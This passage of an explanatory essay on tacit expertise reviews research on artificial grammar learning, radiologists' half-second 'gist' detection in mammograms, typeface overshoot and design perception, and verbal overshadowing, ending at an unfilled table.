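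To measure the two, they asked people after each judgement what it was based on. "Guess" meant that they might as well have flipped a coin. "Intuition" meant that they had some confidence but no idea why. "Rules" meant that they could state a rule if asked, and "memory" that they remembered a string or part of one. People almost never chose the fifth option, which was for knowledge they had before the experiment.

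| Answer | Aware of knowing that the string is right or wrong? | Aware of knowing why? |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | No | No |
| Intuition | Yes | No |
| Rules or memory | Yes | Yes, at least partly |

In the first experiment, 25 volunteers copied out strings and then got 64% of the test strings right. They attributed 81% of their answers to guessing or intuition, and 65% of those were right, compared with 76% of the answers they attributed to rules or memory. People who claimed a rule or a memory were more likely to misjudge the same string twice, presumably because someone who believes a false rule applies it every time.

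The second experiment, with 80 volunteers, also asked for a confidence rating from 50%, a pure guess, to 100%. If people are right more often than chance when they believe they are guessing, they have knowledge they are unaware of. The volunteers were right 57% of the time when they gave a 50% rating. Another test is whether people are more confident when they are right. The volunteers were only slightly more confident, averaging 69% when they were right and 66% when they were wrong, so they could barely tell which of their answers to trust.

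Self-reports are imprecise evidence, and some of these were contradictory. Participants' confidence in answers they labelled "guess" averaged 56%, when by definition it should have been 50%. Participants who claimed to know a rule didn't have to state it. Someone who half-remembers a pair of letters might well choose "intuition", so a critic such as Perruchet could argue that they were conscious of the fragment after all.

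Dienes and Scott answer that the labels reflect a real difference, because distraction affected the two kinds of answer differently. Some volunteers had to call out random numbers in time with a metronome while they studied the strings. Answers labelled as guesses or intuition stayed around 60% accurate regardless. Answers labelled as based on rules or memory were generally more than 70% accurate, but fell to 60% among people who had been looking for rules while calling out numbers. This difference would be hard to explain if people were choosing the labels arbitrarily.

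Two further findings suggest that such reports deserve some trust. In *Can unconscious knowledge allow control in sequence learning?*, Fu, Dienes and Fu compared what people said about their awareness with how well they could control their use of the knowledge, and the two measures agreed in the first experiment. Dienes and Scott also describe a study in which Tymann and Dienes warned people that they were underconfident. People then called fewer answers guesses, but they could not pick out the guesses that deserved more confidence. It seems their earlier reports of guessing were not just modesty.

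But how much of the knowledge is unconscious depends heavily on the task. In the first experiment, people copied strings they could see and attributed 81% of their answers to guessing or intuition. In the second, volunteers who memorised strings without distraction attributed only 56% of their answers to guessing or intuition, although the two groups were almost equally accurate overall.

### How far this resembles professional work

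Someone sorting letter strings has had minutes of practice, while chick sexers train for months. Dienes and Scott admit that their test periods "scarcely match" the time people spend learning a language or music. They wondered whether practice would turn guesses into intuitions, by making people aware that they knew something, but found no sign of this over about a hundred judgements. Their volunteers' accuracy fell from 67% to 61% when they judged the same strings again. Unlike chick sexers, the volunteers were never told which of their answers were right.

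Anyone can also see the letters and tell an X from a V, whereas a novice looking at a chick may not find the bead or notice that it bulges. Experiments with artificial grammars therefore test how people learn which arrangements are normal, and leave out most of what perceptual learning involves. The experimenter's grammar also determines which strings are lawful, while no such standard defines many of the faults in a poster.

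The mechanism may carry over to design. A designer who has looked at thousands of posters has seen which elements usually sit next to each other and roughly how far apart, so a date that crowds a sponsor's logo could strike her as odd in the way that SV does. None of these experiments tested that. If she relied on familiarity alone, she would make the same kinds of mistake as the students. She could overlook the fault in a poster whose elements all have their usual neighbours but read in the wrong order, and she could reject a good layout because she had never seen one like it.

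## Mammograms: detecting an abnormality without locating it

Radiologists have had far more practice than people who sort letter strings in laboratory experiments, and a biopsy can often show whether they were right. Some radiologists say that certain images look bad at first glance, before they have found anything wrong. Psychologists have tested this feeling by showing radiologists mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) for about half a second.

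### Rating without finding

The method dates from 1975, when Kundel and Nodine showed radiologists chest X-rays for a fifth of a second and found they could detect an abnormality with 70% accuracy. In 2013, Karla Evans, Jeremy Wolfe and three colleagues tried it with mammograms. Their radiologists saw the left and right breasts side by side for 250 to 2,000 milliseconds, then rated how abnormal the images looked from 0 to 100. *Finding cancer in mammograms* (Carrigan, Wardle and Rich, 2018) puts the radiologists' sensitivity (d′) at about 0.7 for the shortest exposure and about 1 for the longest. After half-second exposures, the radiologists also had to click on a blank outline of the breasts to mark the abnormality, and they did no better than chance.

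People without medical training could not do the rating. Specialists can also do it with prostate images, three-dimensional mammograms and the microscope images of cervical cells that cytologists examine, according to Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021) in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*.

*A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) reports four more experiments, with 49 breast specialists, to find out what the radiologists were responding to. Half of the 120 cases showed cancers, which were all subtle and averaged about 18 millimetres across. The researchers left out calcifications because spotting a bright white dot would prove little. In the first experiment, 14 radiologists saw both breasts for half a second and reached a d′ of just over 1. Their clicks landed on the abnormal region 21% of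 the time, compared with 18% for random clicks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Evans and colleagues call what the radiologists picked up the "gist" of abnormality. They varied the images to see which changes would destroy it.

| What radiologists saw for half a second | d′ |
|---|---|
| Both breasts of one woman | just over 1 |
| A breast with a lesion, beside another woman's normal breast | 0.66 |
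| A single breast with a lesion | 1.16 |
| A single lesion-free breast, from a woman with a lesion in the other | 0.59 |
| A small patch of tissue without the lesion | 0.33–0.40 |
| Both breasts, coarse detail only | 0.26 |
| Both breasts, fine detail only | 0.96 |

### Asymmetry, density, texture and luck

A woman's breasts are roughly mirror images, so a radiologist might detect an abnormality by noticing that they don't match. To test this, Evans and colleagues paired images of breasts from two different women, in both normal and abnormal cases. The radiologists did worse with these pairs but still beat chance, and they did well with a single breast, so asymmetry may help but they don't need it.

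The radiologists might also have been judging breast density, which the evidence does not fully rule out. Dense tissue looks white on a mammogram, and women with dense breasts have a higher risk of cancer. When two other radiologists rated the density of the same images, their ratings had almost no correlation (.02) with the ratings of abnormality. But in the mismatched pairs, someone sorting by density alone would have scored about as well as the radiologists who judged abnormality, and Evans and colleagues accept that a larger experiment might find a connection.

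The third experiment tested coarse and fine detail separately. When the researchers blurred the mammograms so that only broad patches of light and dark remained, nine radiologists did little better than chance. When they removed the broad patches and kept the fine texture, the radiologists did almost as well as with intact images. This is surprising because people usually take in the coarse layout of an ordinary scene first. It is also further evidence that the radiologists were not relying on breast density, which should still be visible in a blurred image.

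Radiologists rated the breast opposite the one with the lesion as more abnormal than the breasts of healthy women, even though it contained no visible lesion. This is the best evidence against the remaining explanation, which is luck. In half a second a radiologist can look at perhaps two places, and one of them might happen to be the lesion. With no lesion to see, the radiologists must have been responding to something in tissue that would pass as normal in an ordinary reading.

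Patches of lesion-free tissue gave a similar result, whichever breast they came from. Each patch showed about an eighth of a breast. If eight patches carried independent signals, a radiologist who combined them would multiply her d′ by the square root of eight, raising it from 0.33–0.40 to roughly 1. Weak signs all over the breast could therefore explain her performance with the whole image.

One result fits this explanation less well. Evans and colleagues also paired images of a breast with a lesion and the lesion-free breast of a different cancer patient. Both images should have carried the sign, so d′ should have been higher than the 0.66 found when the second breast came from a healthy woman. Instead it was about 0.4, though this was not significantly lower than 0.66.

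### A learned sense of normal tissue

Evans and colleagues think people take in a scene by two routes. Through the selective route, which needs attention, they recognise one or very few objects at a time. The non-selective route covers the whole scene at once and extracts global image statistics, such as the average slant of many lines or the average size of many objects. These statistics can be enough for a viewer to tell a city from a natural landscape before recognising anything in the scene.

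A radiologist who reads thousands of mammograms a year could learn in this way what the texture of healthy tissue is usually like. Tissue that departs from it slightly in many places would look wrong to her, but no single place would look wrong enough to point to. People in artificial grammar experiments similarly come to find certain letter pairs odd, although in their case a psychologist can list the pairs.

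Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023), in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, describe evidence that such statistics matter in ordinary vision. Researchers can generate an image that has the same statistics as a photograph but contains no recognisable objects, and people who see the two for a fifth of a second cannot tell them apart. Radiologists cannot say what they are responding to in a mammogram, and researchers have not yet worked out which statistics distinguish abnormal mammograms from normal ones. Detecting the gist is therefore a better candidate than chick sexing for a skill that nobody can put into words, although someone may yet find the rule, as Biederman and Shiffrar did for chick sexing.

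Kundel and Nodine thought instead that a radiologist first compares the whole image, at a glance, with a mental template of a normal one, and then moves her eyes to whatever deviates. This requires her to get some information about location from the first glance. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) use household examples to illustrate the difference between recognising what a scene contains and knowing where things are in it. After a glance at a kitchen, you know where to look for the toaster, but after a glance at a bookshelf, you may know that it holds textbooks without knowing where any particular book is.

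### Whether radiologists really lack the location

Carrigan and colleagues doubted that radiologists could detect a mass without having any idea where it was. They showed 12 experienced readers 160 single-breast mammograms for either 250 or 1,000 milliseconds. Half of the mammograms contained one mass. Some masses were obvious against fatty tissue, and others were hard to see in dense tissue. The readers said whether there was a mass and then clicked on it.

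When readers saw hard images for 250 milliseconds, their sensitivity was low (d′ = 0.44), but when they correctly reported a mass, they clicked inside it 10.8% of the time, compared with 4.4% for random clicks. For obvious masses, they did so about 35% of the time. With a full second, readers located about 24% of the hard masses they reported and 55% of the obvious ones.

Many of the remaining clicks were near misses. When Carrigan and colleagues also accepted clicks within 27 millimetres of a mass, the score for the hard images at 250 milliseconds rose to 20.4%, against a chance level of 9.1%. On one image, three readers clicked on the same harmless feature, so they had located something other than the cancer.

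Lucky guesses can also look like detection without localisation. Suppose a reader sees 8 of 20 masses and says "mass" for a quarter of the images in which she sees nothing. She will get credit for detecting 3 of the other 12, and her clicks on those will almost always be wrong. On the hard images, Carrigan and colleagues found no sign that correct detections with wrong locations were more common than guessing would produce, but they had too few cases for a reliable test.

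The 2013 and 2016 experiments included images of architectural distortions, in which the tissue's normal pattern is disrupted but there is no distinct mass to click on, whereas Carrigan and colleagues used only distinct masses. They also point out that failing to find above-chance localisation does not show that there was none. It seems likely that radiologists who detect a mass at a glance usually have a rough idea where it is. The evidence for detection without localisation therefore comes mainly from the lesion-free images, where radiologists aren't failing to locate anything because no lesion is visible.

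### Before the cancer is visible

If the sign is spread through the tissue, it might appear before a tumour does. Brennan and colleagues showed 23 Australian and New Zealand breast specialists 200 single-breast mammograms for half a second each. Forty of the mammograms came from women who had a clear result at the time but were diagnosed with cancer two years later. Even in hindsight, these images showed no sign of cancer.

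The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a radiologist rates a randomly chosen abnormal image higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. The median radiologist scored 0.81 for visible cancers, 0.64 for the opposite breast, and only 0.555 for images taken before any sign was visible. Twenty of the 23 radiologists scored above 0.5 on those early images, so the effect is probably real, but a radiologist who relied on it would be wrong almost as often as one who guessed.

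Brennan and colleagues also retested the lucky-glance explanation. The radiologists had been looking at a cross in the centre of the screen just before each image appeared, so lucky glances should have landed more often on large lesions and those near the centre. Neither lesion size nor distance from the centre made a significant difference. However, the test used the average ratings of only the two best readers, with 40 images in each group, so it could have missed a modest effect.

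The choice of images can also produce or hide effects this small. Raat, Farr and colleagues later found that their early images happened to be less dense than their normal ones. Untrained people in the study rated the early images as more normal than the normal ones, apparently because they judged by density or complexity. Radiologists rated the early images as more abnormal, even though judging by density would have led to the opposite rating.

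### How consistent the impression is

Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023) tested 39 readers on 160 images, and again about seven weeks later, to find out whether the same radiologist has the same impression twice (*Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*). The average AUC for visible cancers barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.72, but individual readers' AUCs ranged from 0.47, no better than guessing, to 0.87.

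Their ratings of particular images were much less stable. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, the median reader's two rounds of ratings agreed at 0.52, and 13 of the 39 readers reached 0.6, the usual minimum for research. Agreement between readers was 0.31. But when the researchers averaged all 39 ratings for each image, the averages from the two rounds agreed at 0.96. The images evidently differ in a stable way that individual radiologists detect unreliably.

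About a third of the readers did clearly better than the rest, and Gandomkar and colleagues call them "Gist Experts". These readers were also more consistent, which is partly inevitable because someone whose ratings fluctuate at random can't score well. They spent more of their time on diagnostic mammograms, but this difference could be due to chance because the researchers compared the groups on about twenty characteristics. In earlier work by the same research group, the readers who did best at a glance were not necessarily the best at normal reading.

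A strong bad impression was still informative. Among the 20 images that a reader rated most abnormal, an average of 11 showed cancer and 2 were normal. Among the 20 she rated least abnormal, an average of 5 showed cancer and 4 were normal. Picking 20 images at random would have given 5 of each, so the lack of a bad impression was uninformative.

### Teaching untrained people to see it

A page of instructions greatly improved novices' judgements of chicks, but nothing similar has worked for mammograms. Raat, Farr and colleagues gave 23 students a short slide presentation on how mammograms work and what abnormalities commonly look like. The students remained at chance, whether they saw the images for half a second or for as long as they liked. The comparison with chicks isn't quite fair, because the presentation described visible lesions, and nobody can describe the gist.

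Practice can improve people's ability to detect abnormal mammograms. Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans trained 15 people without medical experience over nine sessions, telling them after each mammogram which category it belonged to but never where to look or what to look for. Twelve improved, nine of them steadily enough for the researchers to call them "learners". The learners even got better at picking out images with no visible lesion, which a leading computer program for detecting breast cancer struggled with. But a week later they had retained little of the improvement. The researchers note that radiologists' performance at a glance correlates with how many cases they read in a year rather than with their years of experience, so the skill may fade without constant practice.

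In *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* (DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues, 2023), 20 students learned to classify microscope images of skin. After each answer, a program gave the correct category and highlighted any diseased area. Immediately after training, they could tell diseased from normal skin in half a second, and could also name the type of disease, both more accurately than chance. Some aspects of their performance were related to how quickly they had learned what normal skin looks like, which fits Kundel and Nodine's idea of a normal template. However, because the students had learned from highlighted areas, they may have been recognising local features rather than sensing a pattern across the whole image.

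### One flagged woman in ninety

A d′ of 1 looks respectable in an experiment where half the images are abnormal. With 69% hits and 31% false alarms, 69 of every 100 images a radiologist flags are abnormal. At the same rates, that share would be much lower in screening because very few of the women have cancer.

Suppose 100,000 women attend screening and 500 of them have cancer. At a glance, the radiologist flags 345 of the women with cancer. She also flags 30,845 (31%) of the 99,500 women without it. Only about 1 in 90 of the 31,190 women she flags has cancer, a little over twice the rate of 1 in 200 among all the women screened.

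*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in a German screening programme recalled 41.9 of every 1,000 women for further tests and found cancer in 6.2, about 1 in 7 of those recalled. More than half of the 461,818 women were in a group whose radiologists could use AI support. A half-second glance would have flagged 312 per 1,000. The half-second experiments mostly used subtle cancers, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

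In laboratory comparisons, radiologists also do better with normal viewing. Raat, Farr and colleagues cite a d′ of 1.9 for mammograms examined freely and about 1 for those seen at a glance, compared with 2.5 and 1.0 for chest X-rays. The advantage seems to come from searching, not just from having more time. When Raat, Farr and colleagues asked radiologists to go by their first impression, with no time limit, the radiologists took about 5.5 seconds per image and did not do consistently better than with half a second. A routine clinical reading takes more than two minutes.

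Brennan and colleagues suggest briefly showing the radiologist each mammogram before the normal reading, and sending it to a second reader if it seems abnormal at first glance but the radiologist finds nothing in the full reading. With a false-alarm rate of 31%, nearly a third of healthy women would have their mammograms read a second time. Gandomkar and colleagues advise radiologists not to ignore a strong sense that something is wrong, and to keep searching when they have no such sense.

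## Typefaces and composition: what design training does to the eye

Type designers can check their visual judgement with a ruler, as radiologists can with a biopsy, but in one very common case they trust their eyes over the measurement. If a designer draws a capital O exactly as tall as a capital H, the O looks too small.

### The O that has to be too tall

Type designers draw an O slightly taller than an H, extending a little above and below it, so that the two look the same height. Tobias Frere-Jones, a type designer, explains why in Slate (2015). The top and bottom edges of an H lie along the lines that mark the height of the capitals. If an O is drawn to the same height, only a narrow sliver of it reaches those lines, and readers conclude, "wrongly, but very reliably", that the whole letter is too small. Designers call the correction overshoot and also apply it to the points of A and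 V.

Overshoot on an O is typically 1 to 3% of the height of the capitals. Designers often measure type in units of a thousandth of an em, the nominal size of the type. The capitals in Adobe's Times Roman are 673 units tall, according to font data that David Perrell posted to a mailing list, so 1 to 3% would be about 7 to 20 units. In 12-point type, 20 units is less than a tenth of a millimetre. Peter Karow's handbook *Digital Formats for Typefaces* recommends 3% for an O and 5% for an A, which would be 20 and 34 units here.

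Type companies have written the correction down. Microsoft's *Character design standards* require flat-topped capitals to have exactly the same height in most text fonts, and set a separate value for round ones. A program could check a font against those standards. Monotype's *Lack of Overshoots* warns beginners that text looks irregular without overshoot, but adds that the right amount depends on the font's style and intended size, and that they will have to learn to judge it "by eye". Ohno Type School has a rule for part of that judgement. The narrower the style, the less overshoot it needs, because a change in height is more obvious in a narrow letter.

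So overshoot can be explained in words, and hearing the rule helps. A beginner can make every O 2% taller on her first afternoon, but she still lacks an eye for the last few units. In *Too much overshoot?*, a discussion on a forum for type designers, someone posted two nearly identical lines of capitals and asked which looked better. Two members chose the bottom line, and both said that the O in the top line needed to be bigger or to overshoot more. They were right about the O, but neither mentioned that the E and Z in the bottom line were also two thousandths shorter than the H. This is only an anecdote, since they knew from the discussion where to look, and two people guessing would both choose the bottom line one time in four.

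Frere-Jones writes as if everyone sees the O as too short. If he is right, untrained readers have the same impression as designers, and training teaches people to trace that impression to the O and correct the letter. But these are working rules from type designers, none of whom offers an experiment comparing designers with other readers.

### Whether designers see typefaces differently

Mary Dyson, who taught in the typography department at the University of Reading, ran experiments of that kind. In *Applying psychological theory to typography*, Dyson (2014) reports that the typeface affects untrained readers, even though they have good reason to ignore it, since a word is the same word in any typeface. The readers saw a string of letters, then a second string with the letters in a different order, and judged whether one letter had changed. With four-letter strings, they were more accurate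 when both were in the same font than when one was in Bodoni and the other in Verdana. With five or six letters the advantage disappeared, perhaps because the task had become too hard.

Dyson borrowed an idea from research on colour for her work on designers. The wavelengths in a rainbow change smoothly, but people see bands. They find it harder to tell two greens apart than to tell a green from a blue, even when the difference in wavelength is the same. Psychologists call this categorical perception. Trained musicians, unlike people without musical training, show it for musical intervals, so Dyson wanted to know whether designers show it for typefaces.

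Type designers drew a series of twelve fonts that changed from Times to Helvetica in equal steps, and another that changed from Garamond to Bodoni. Students with some design training looked at paragraphs set in these fonts and said which end of the series each one resembled more. On average, eight students switched from answering "Times" to answering "Helvetica" at about the seventh font. The students also saw pairs of paragraphs and said whether the fonts were the same or different. When the fonts were two steps apart, the students did better with pairs around the seventh font, such as the sixth and eighth, than with pairs near either end.

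That is categorical perception, but the result is fragile. Dyson's *Do Designers Show Categorical Perception of Typefaces?* found the effect between Times and Helvetica but not between Garamond and Bodoni. Times has serifs, the small strokes at the ends of letters, and Helvetica has none, so the students may have been reacting mainly to the point where the serifs faded out. Dyson did not test anyone without design training, so the experiment cannot show that training produced the effect.

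A study she published with Caroline Stott in 2012 did include untrained people. Earlier research had found that faces are much harder to recognise upside down. Experts on particular dog breeds have the same trouble with upside-down pictures of those breeds, while novices do not. Dyson and Stott so predicted that designers would have this trouble with type. Participants compared the fonts of two paragraphs, which were either upright or flipped top to bottom. Designers did worse when the paragraphs were flipped, while people without design training did about equally well either way.

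Dyson's explanation is that designers judge a font by relations within the letters, such as where a stroke is thick and where it is thin. Flipping a letter disturbs those relations, so it would affect designers more than people who compare separate parts, such as the serifs. The experiment is good evidence that designers look at type differently, but it does not measure how much better they are, because Dyson adjusted the difference between the fonts for each person, aiming for a score of about 75%. The designers had also chosen to study typography, so they may have differed from other people before their training began.

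The font people have just read can also affect how they classify other fonts. Eight participants with some typographic training classified the fonts that fell between Garamond and Bodoni, each time after reading a statement. They were less likely to call the in-between fonts Garamond if the statement was in Garamond. A statement in Bodoni had no clear effect, and Dyson says she has no convincing explanation for the difference.

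In all these experiments, people compared letters or fonts. Nobody asked them whether a font was well drawn or had a mistake in it, so the results are evidence about perceptual expertise and only indirectly about error detection.

### Paintings with something moved

Psychologists have come closer to testing detection by disrupting the composition of paintings by well-known artists. They were testing the theory of "visual rightness", which holds that a good composition has a structure that anyone can see is right, even without training in art.

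*An empirical evaluation of the visual rightness theory of pictorial composition* (1999) compared 16 paintings with less well organised versions made for the study. Design professionals identified the originals 64% of the time and untrained people 55%, where chance was 50%. The difference was statistically significant, but 64% is only about what people score on letter strings after copying them for a few minutes. The professionals may also have seen some of the paintings before, in which case the altered versions could have looked odd to them as an unfamiliar pair of letters does.

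The same researchers then removed a major element from each of six pictures and asked people to put it back. Many of the trained and untrained participants agreed on a place that suited the picture's structure but was not where the artist had put the element. The researchers concluded that untrained people can sense the main structure of a composition, but that choosing between several versions of it takes training. The result also raises a doubt about the scoring. If both groups see another place as right, the artist's version is not the only good one, and a person who prefers the altered version has not necessarily missed an error.

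*An empirical investigation of the visual rightness theory of picture perception* (Locher, 2003) tested whether adults without art training could tell original paintings from versions with major or minor disruptions to their main structure. They did better than chance with the major disruptions but not with the minor ones. They did best on abstract paintings when they thought about composition and form, and best on representational paintings when they thought about content and realism. Because the study included only untrained people, it does not show whether a professional would have noticed the minor disruptions.

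In *Is There a Timeless Truth for Good Arrangement of Paintings*, Thömmes, Hübner and Hayn-Leichsenring (2024) asked 95 untrained people and 27 with a background in art or design to arrange paintings on a screen so that they looked harmonious. The paintings came from five walls of the collector Albert Barnes's collection, which none of the participants had heard of. Barnes hung his paintings in roughly symmetrical groups, and the arrangement has stayed the same since 1951. On most of the five walls, he had placed a large painting in the centre and a smaller one above or below it.

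| | Untrained people | Trained people | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the original of an altered painting (1999) | 55% | 64% | 50% |
| Put Barnes's main painting in the centre | 48.0% | 54.8% | 10.8% |
| Put his smaller central painting in the centre | 16.1% | 32.4% | 10.1% |

Training made no clear difference to where people placed the main painting, since the gap could be due to chance. But trained people centred the smaller painting twice as often as untrained people. As in the 1999 study, untrained people shared the broad idea of the composition, and the trained group differed on a finer choice. The only standard here is Barnes's taste, though, so hanging the small picture elsewhere isn't an error.

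Trained people also seem to look at pictures differently. Wilson and Chatterjee (2005) describe a study in which Nodine, Locher and Krupinski treated short gazes as a survey of the whole composition and long gazes as scrutiny of its parts. Compared with untrained viewers, people trained in art made relatively more short gazes at unbalanced pictures and relatively fewer at balanced ones. Perhaps they sensed the imbalance and looked over the composition again to find it. Eye movements alone cannot confirm this, because they show only where a person looked.

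Mondrian's grids of black lines should be a good test, since critics celebrate their fine balance. Johnson, Muday and Schirillo (2010), in *When Viewing Variations in Paintings by Mondrian*, note that people prefer the paintings in their original orientation to a rotated one. Rotation both tilts the lines and changes the balance, so either could explain the preference. *Mondrian's Balance* reports that the first experiments with digitally altered versions tend to cast doubt on how finely balanced the paintings are.

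Viewers did even worse in an early computer experiment. Noll (1966) programmed a computer to scatter short bars at random within a circle, and adjusted the picture by trial and error until it resembled Mondrian's *Composition with Lines*. *Human or Machine* reports that only 28% of 100 viewers correctly identified the computer's picture, and 59% preferred it to the Mondrian. Guessing would have given a score of about 50%, so the viewers could see a difference between the two pictures but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

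### A formula for balance

Psychologists have put part of the feeling for balance into a formula. Rudolf Arnheim proposed that each shape in a picture has a visual weight, and that in a balanced picture these weights are evenly distributed around the centre. Hübner and Fillinger measured this by giving every dark pixel a weight and calculating how far the centre of mass lay from the centre of the picture.

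Suppose a picture contains two black discs. One has an area of 3 cm² and lies 2 cm left of the centre, and the other has an area of 1 cm² and lies 6 cm to the right. Counting distances to the left as negative, the centre of mass is at

(3 × (−2) + 1 × 6) / 4 = 0

so the picture balances like a seesaw with a heavy child sitting close to the middle. If someone moves the small disc in to 2 cm from the centre, the result is (−6 + 2) / 4 = −1, and the picture is 1 cm too heavy on the left.

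Braun, Hofmann and Doerschner (2026) recount in *Being K. Malevich* that this measure accounted for 68% of the variation in people's ratings of balance for pictures made of seven black shapes. It failed in an early test with Japanese calligraphy, and Fillinger and Hübner (2020) suspected this was because viewers saw each image for only a fifth of a second. They showed the same calligraphy for longer, but the measure still did not predict the ratings. McManus, Stöver and Kim (2011), in *Arnheim's Gestalt theory of visual balance*, examined the centre of mass in art photographs and in photographs that experts and non-experts had cropped. Braun and colleagues list them among the critics who find the seesaw model of balance too simple.

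Balance is also a poor guide to what people like. Braun and colleagues gave 22 people without art training the shapes from ten abstract paintings and asked them to make one stable and one dynamic composition from each set. The stable ones were more symmetrical, with shapes often stacked near the bottom. In the dynamic ones, people tilted the shapes and spread them unevenly. Some participants preferred the stable compositions and others the dynamic ones, and scores from the balance formulas were only weakly related to either the ratings or the preferences. A program that rejected every unbalanced poster would therefore reject some that people like because of their imbalance.

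### Misfits and moves

If nobody can give a formula for good composition, designers may not be using one. The architect Christopher Alexander argued in *Notes on the Synthesis of Form* (1964) that people recognise a good fit by failing to find anything wrong. His example is someone searching a box of odd buttons for one that matches a button she has. She rejects one because it is too large or too dark, then another because it has the wrong number of holes, and stops when she finds one that looks no different from hers. She never needs to perceive "matching" as a quality of its own.

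Alexander's reason is that the requirements for a good design are endless. Nobody could list everything that makes a house suit its occupants, but they soon notice a kitchen that is hard to clean or a roof that lets in rain. He calls such failures misfits. On this account, people detect misfits before they have any theory of good design, and they don't need one to do so.

Repair can also work without an explanation, under certain conditions. Alexander thought that builders in traditional societies arrived at well-fitting houses by noticing failures and changing something, even if they did not understand why the change worked. But fixing one misfit may cause another. He imagines a hundred lights. Each light stands for one requirement and is on while that requirement is unmet. A light that is on has an even chance of going off in the next second, but it may come on again if any light connected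 to it is still on.

If none of the lights are connected, they all go off within seconds. If every light is connected to every other, all hundred must happen to go off together, which would take about 2¹⁰⁰ seconds, or more than 10²² years. If they are connected only within ten separate groups of ten, each group takes about 2¹⁰ seconds, or 17 minutes. The number of elements therefore matters less than how much they affect one another. Adjusting a poster until it no longer feels wrong is a sensible way to repair it if its faults are mostly independent, but hopeless if each change disturbs everything else.

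Alexander argues from examples and a thought experiment. His account implies that a person who cannot see a design's misfits will judge that everything fits, which is awkward for anyone checking a design. Locher's untrained viewers could not tell the slightly disturbed paintings from the originals, so by Alexander's test they had no reason to object to either version.

Donald Schön, a philosopher who studied how professionals work, gave more attention to the act of drawing. *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) describes a lesson with an architecture student, whom Schön calls Petra, and her teacher, Quist. Petra is designing a school and cannot fit the building to its sloping site. Quist draws over her plans as he talks. He tells her to impose a simple geometry on the slope, even an arbitrary one, since she can break it later. Once he has drawn it, he sees that the changes of level create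 small spaces next to the classrooms, and that a gallery she had treated as minor could become an important part of the building.

Schön describes each change as a move, and what the designer then sees in the drawing as the situation's "back-talk". Quist had only to recognise the value of the small spaces when they appeared, not to predict them. So a designer can make a good repair before she has located the fault, and she may learn from the move where the fault was. The move may also change her idea of the problem, whereas Alexander's button-matcher knows from the start what she is trying to match.

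The lesson shows how one teacher drew and talked in front of a student. Quist had to explain himself because he was teaching, and he might work differently alone. Schön's analysis does not measure whether the new plan was better than Petra's or whether other architects would have made the same moves.

### What designers say they know

Professional designers have described their own tacit knowledge in much the same terms. For *Demystifying Tacit Knowledge in Graphic Design* (2024), Son, Choi and colleagues interviewed ten designers with 5 to 13 years of experience in fields such as branding, print and screen design. Before the interviews, the researchers drew up a list of 14 characteristics of tacit knowledge from 28 widely cited papers. The list included being hard to write down, coming from practice, and depending on intuition.

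Each designer heard a definition of tacit knowledge, spent about 35 minutes giving examples from their own work, and then had 50 minutes to mark which of the 14 characteristics applied to each example. The researchers sorted the resulting 123 examples by what the knowledge concerned, what the designer did with it, and for what purpose. Of the 113 examples they used to calculate percentages, 54% involved manipulating the design, for instance by creating or adjusting something, 33% involved judging, feeling, predicting or simply possessing knowledge, and 13% involved finding or adapting material.

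The designers thought their knowledge about the contents of the page, such as colour, type and spacing, was the most intuitive and the hardest to communicate. They found working habits easier to explain. Three said that small adjustments can make a design good, but that they often justify them to other people in abstract terms. The designer who told her client that the date "needed room to breathe" was doing the same.

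The items on the list are tacit in different senses. A designer could write down for a new colleague much of how to do enough research before starting a design, or how to produce designs cheaply, so these items are close to what Collins calls relational knowledge. Judging whether a margin looks comfortable is more likely to be something people must learn through practice. Son and colleagues also treat design principles as explicit and knowing when to apply them as tacit. Ryle's weak chess player had the same difficulty applying his maxims.

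Son and colleagues then reviewed 62 tools and methods for supporting graphic designers, and found only one that supported the kind of knowledge they had classed as "feeling". They propose that design software should record a designer's edits, look for recurring sequences and ask the designer what they were for. The software could then show novices suggestions, with reasons, while they work on their own designs. The proposal draws on their finding that designers can show through their actions what they struggle to say. But they did not build such a tool or test whether anybody learned from one.

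The researchers also did not watch the designers at work. The interviews record only what ten designers believe about their own skill. Some thought that a sense of colour was innate, while others thought they had acquired it. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is small. The method also encouraged some of the answers, because the designers described their knowledge by choosing from characteristics that the literature already attributed to tacit knowledge.

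Measurements support only part of what designers say about themselves. Dyson and Stott found that designers compare typefaces differently from non-designers, and the 1999 study found a modest advantage in identifying original paintings. The claim that a designer can feel that a margin is wrong and then correct it still rests mostly on testimony, along with Schön's account of a lesson. To test it, researchers would need to have trained and untrained people find and repair faults in the same layouts, after professional designers had agreed on what the faults were.

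## Giving reasons: when explaining a judgement changes it

Asking a designer why a poster is wrong could change the designer's judgement, though the client who asks probably assumes that at worst the designer will have no answer. Psychologists have found that describing a face can make people worse at recognising it, and that explaining why they like a picture can lead people to choose a different one. People can also give fluent reasons for choices they never made.

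### Describing a bank robber

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, showed people a short video of a staged bank robbery. After twenty minutes on another task, half wrote a description of the robber's face, while the other half listed American states and their capitals. Then everyone tried to pick the robber out of a line-up of eight faces. The success rate was 25 percentage points lower among those who had described him than among those who had not. The psychologists called this verbal overshadowing, and *Why do words hurt* lists later reports of it in memory for colours, music, voices and abstract figures.

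The original experiments were small, and later ones tended to find weaker effects. Laboratories in ten countries therefore repeated the work with the same video and line-up, following a plan registered in advance (Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues, 2014, *Registered replication report*). Because of a mistake in the plan, the first 31 laboratories collected the description straight after the video and then gave people a 20-minute crossword. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler had used a similar order in another of their experiments, but not in the one the laboratories meant to copy. Later, 22 of the laboratories ran a second round in the intended order.

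The table shows the difference in correct identifications between people who described the robber and people who made lists. A negative number means the describers did worse.

| When people described the robber | 1990 | 2014 | 95% confidence interval for 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
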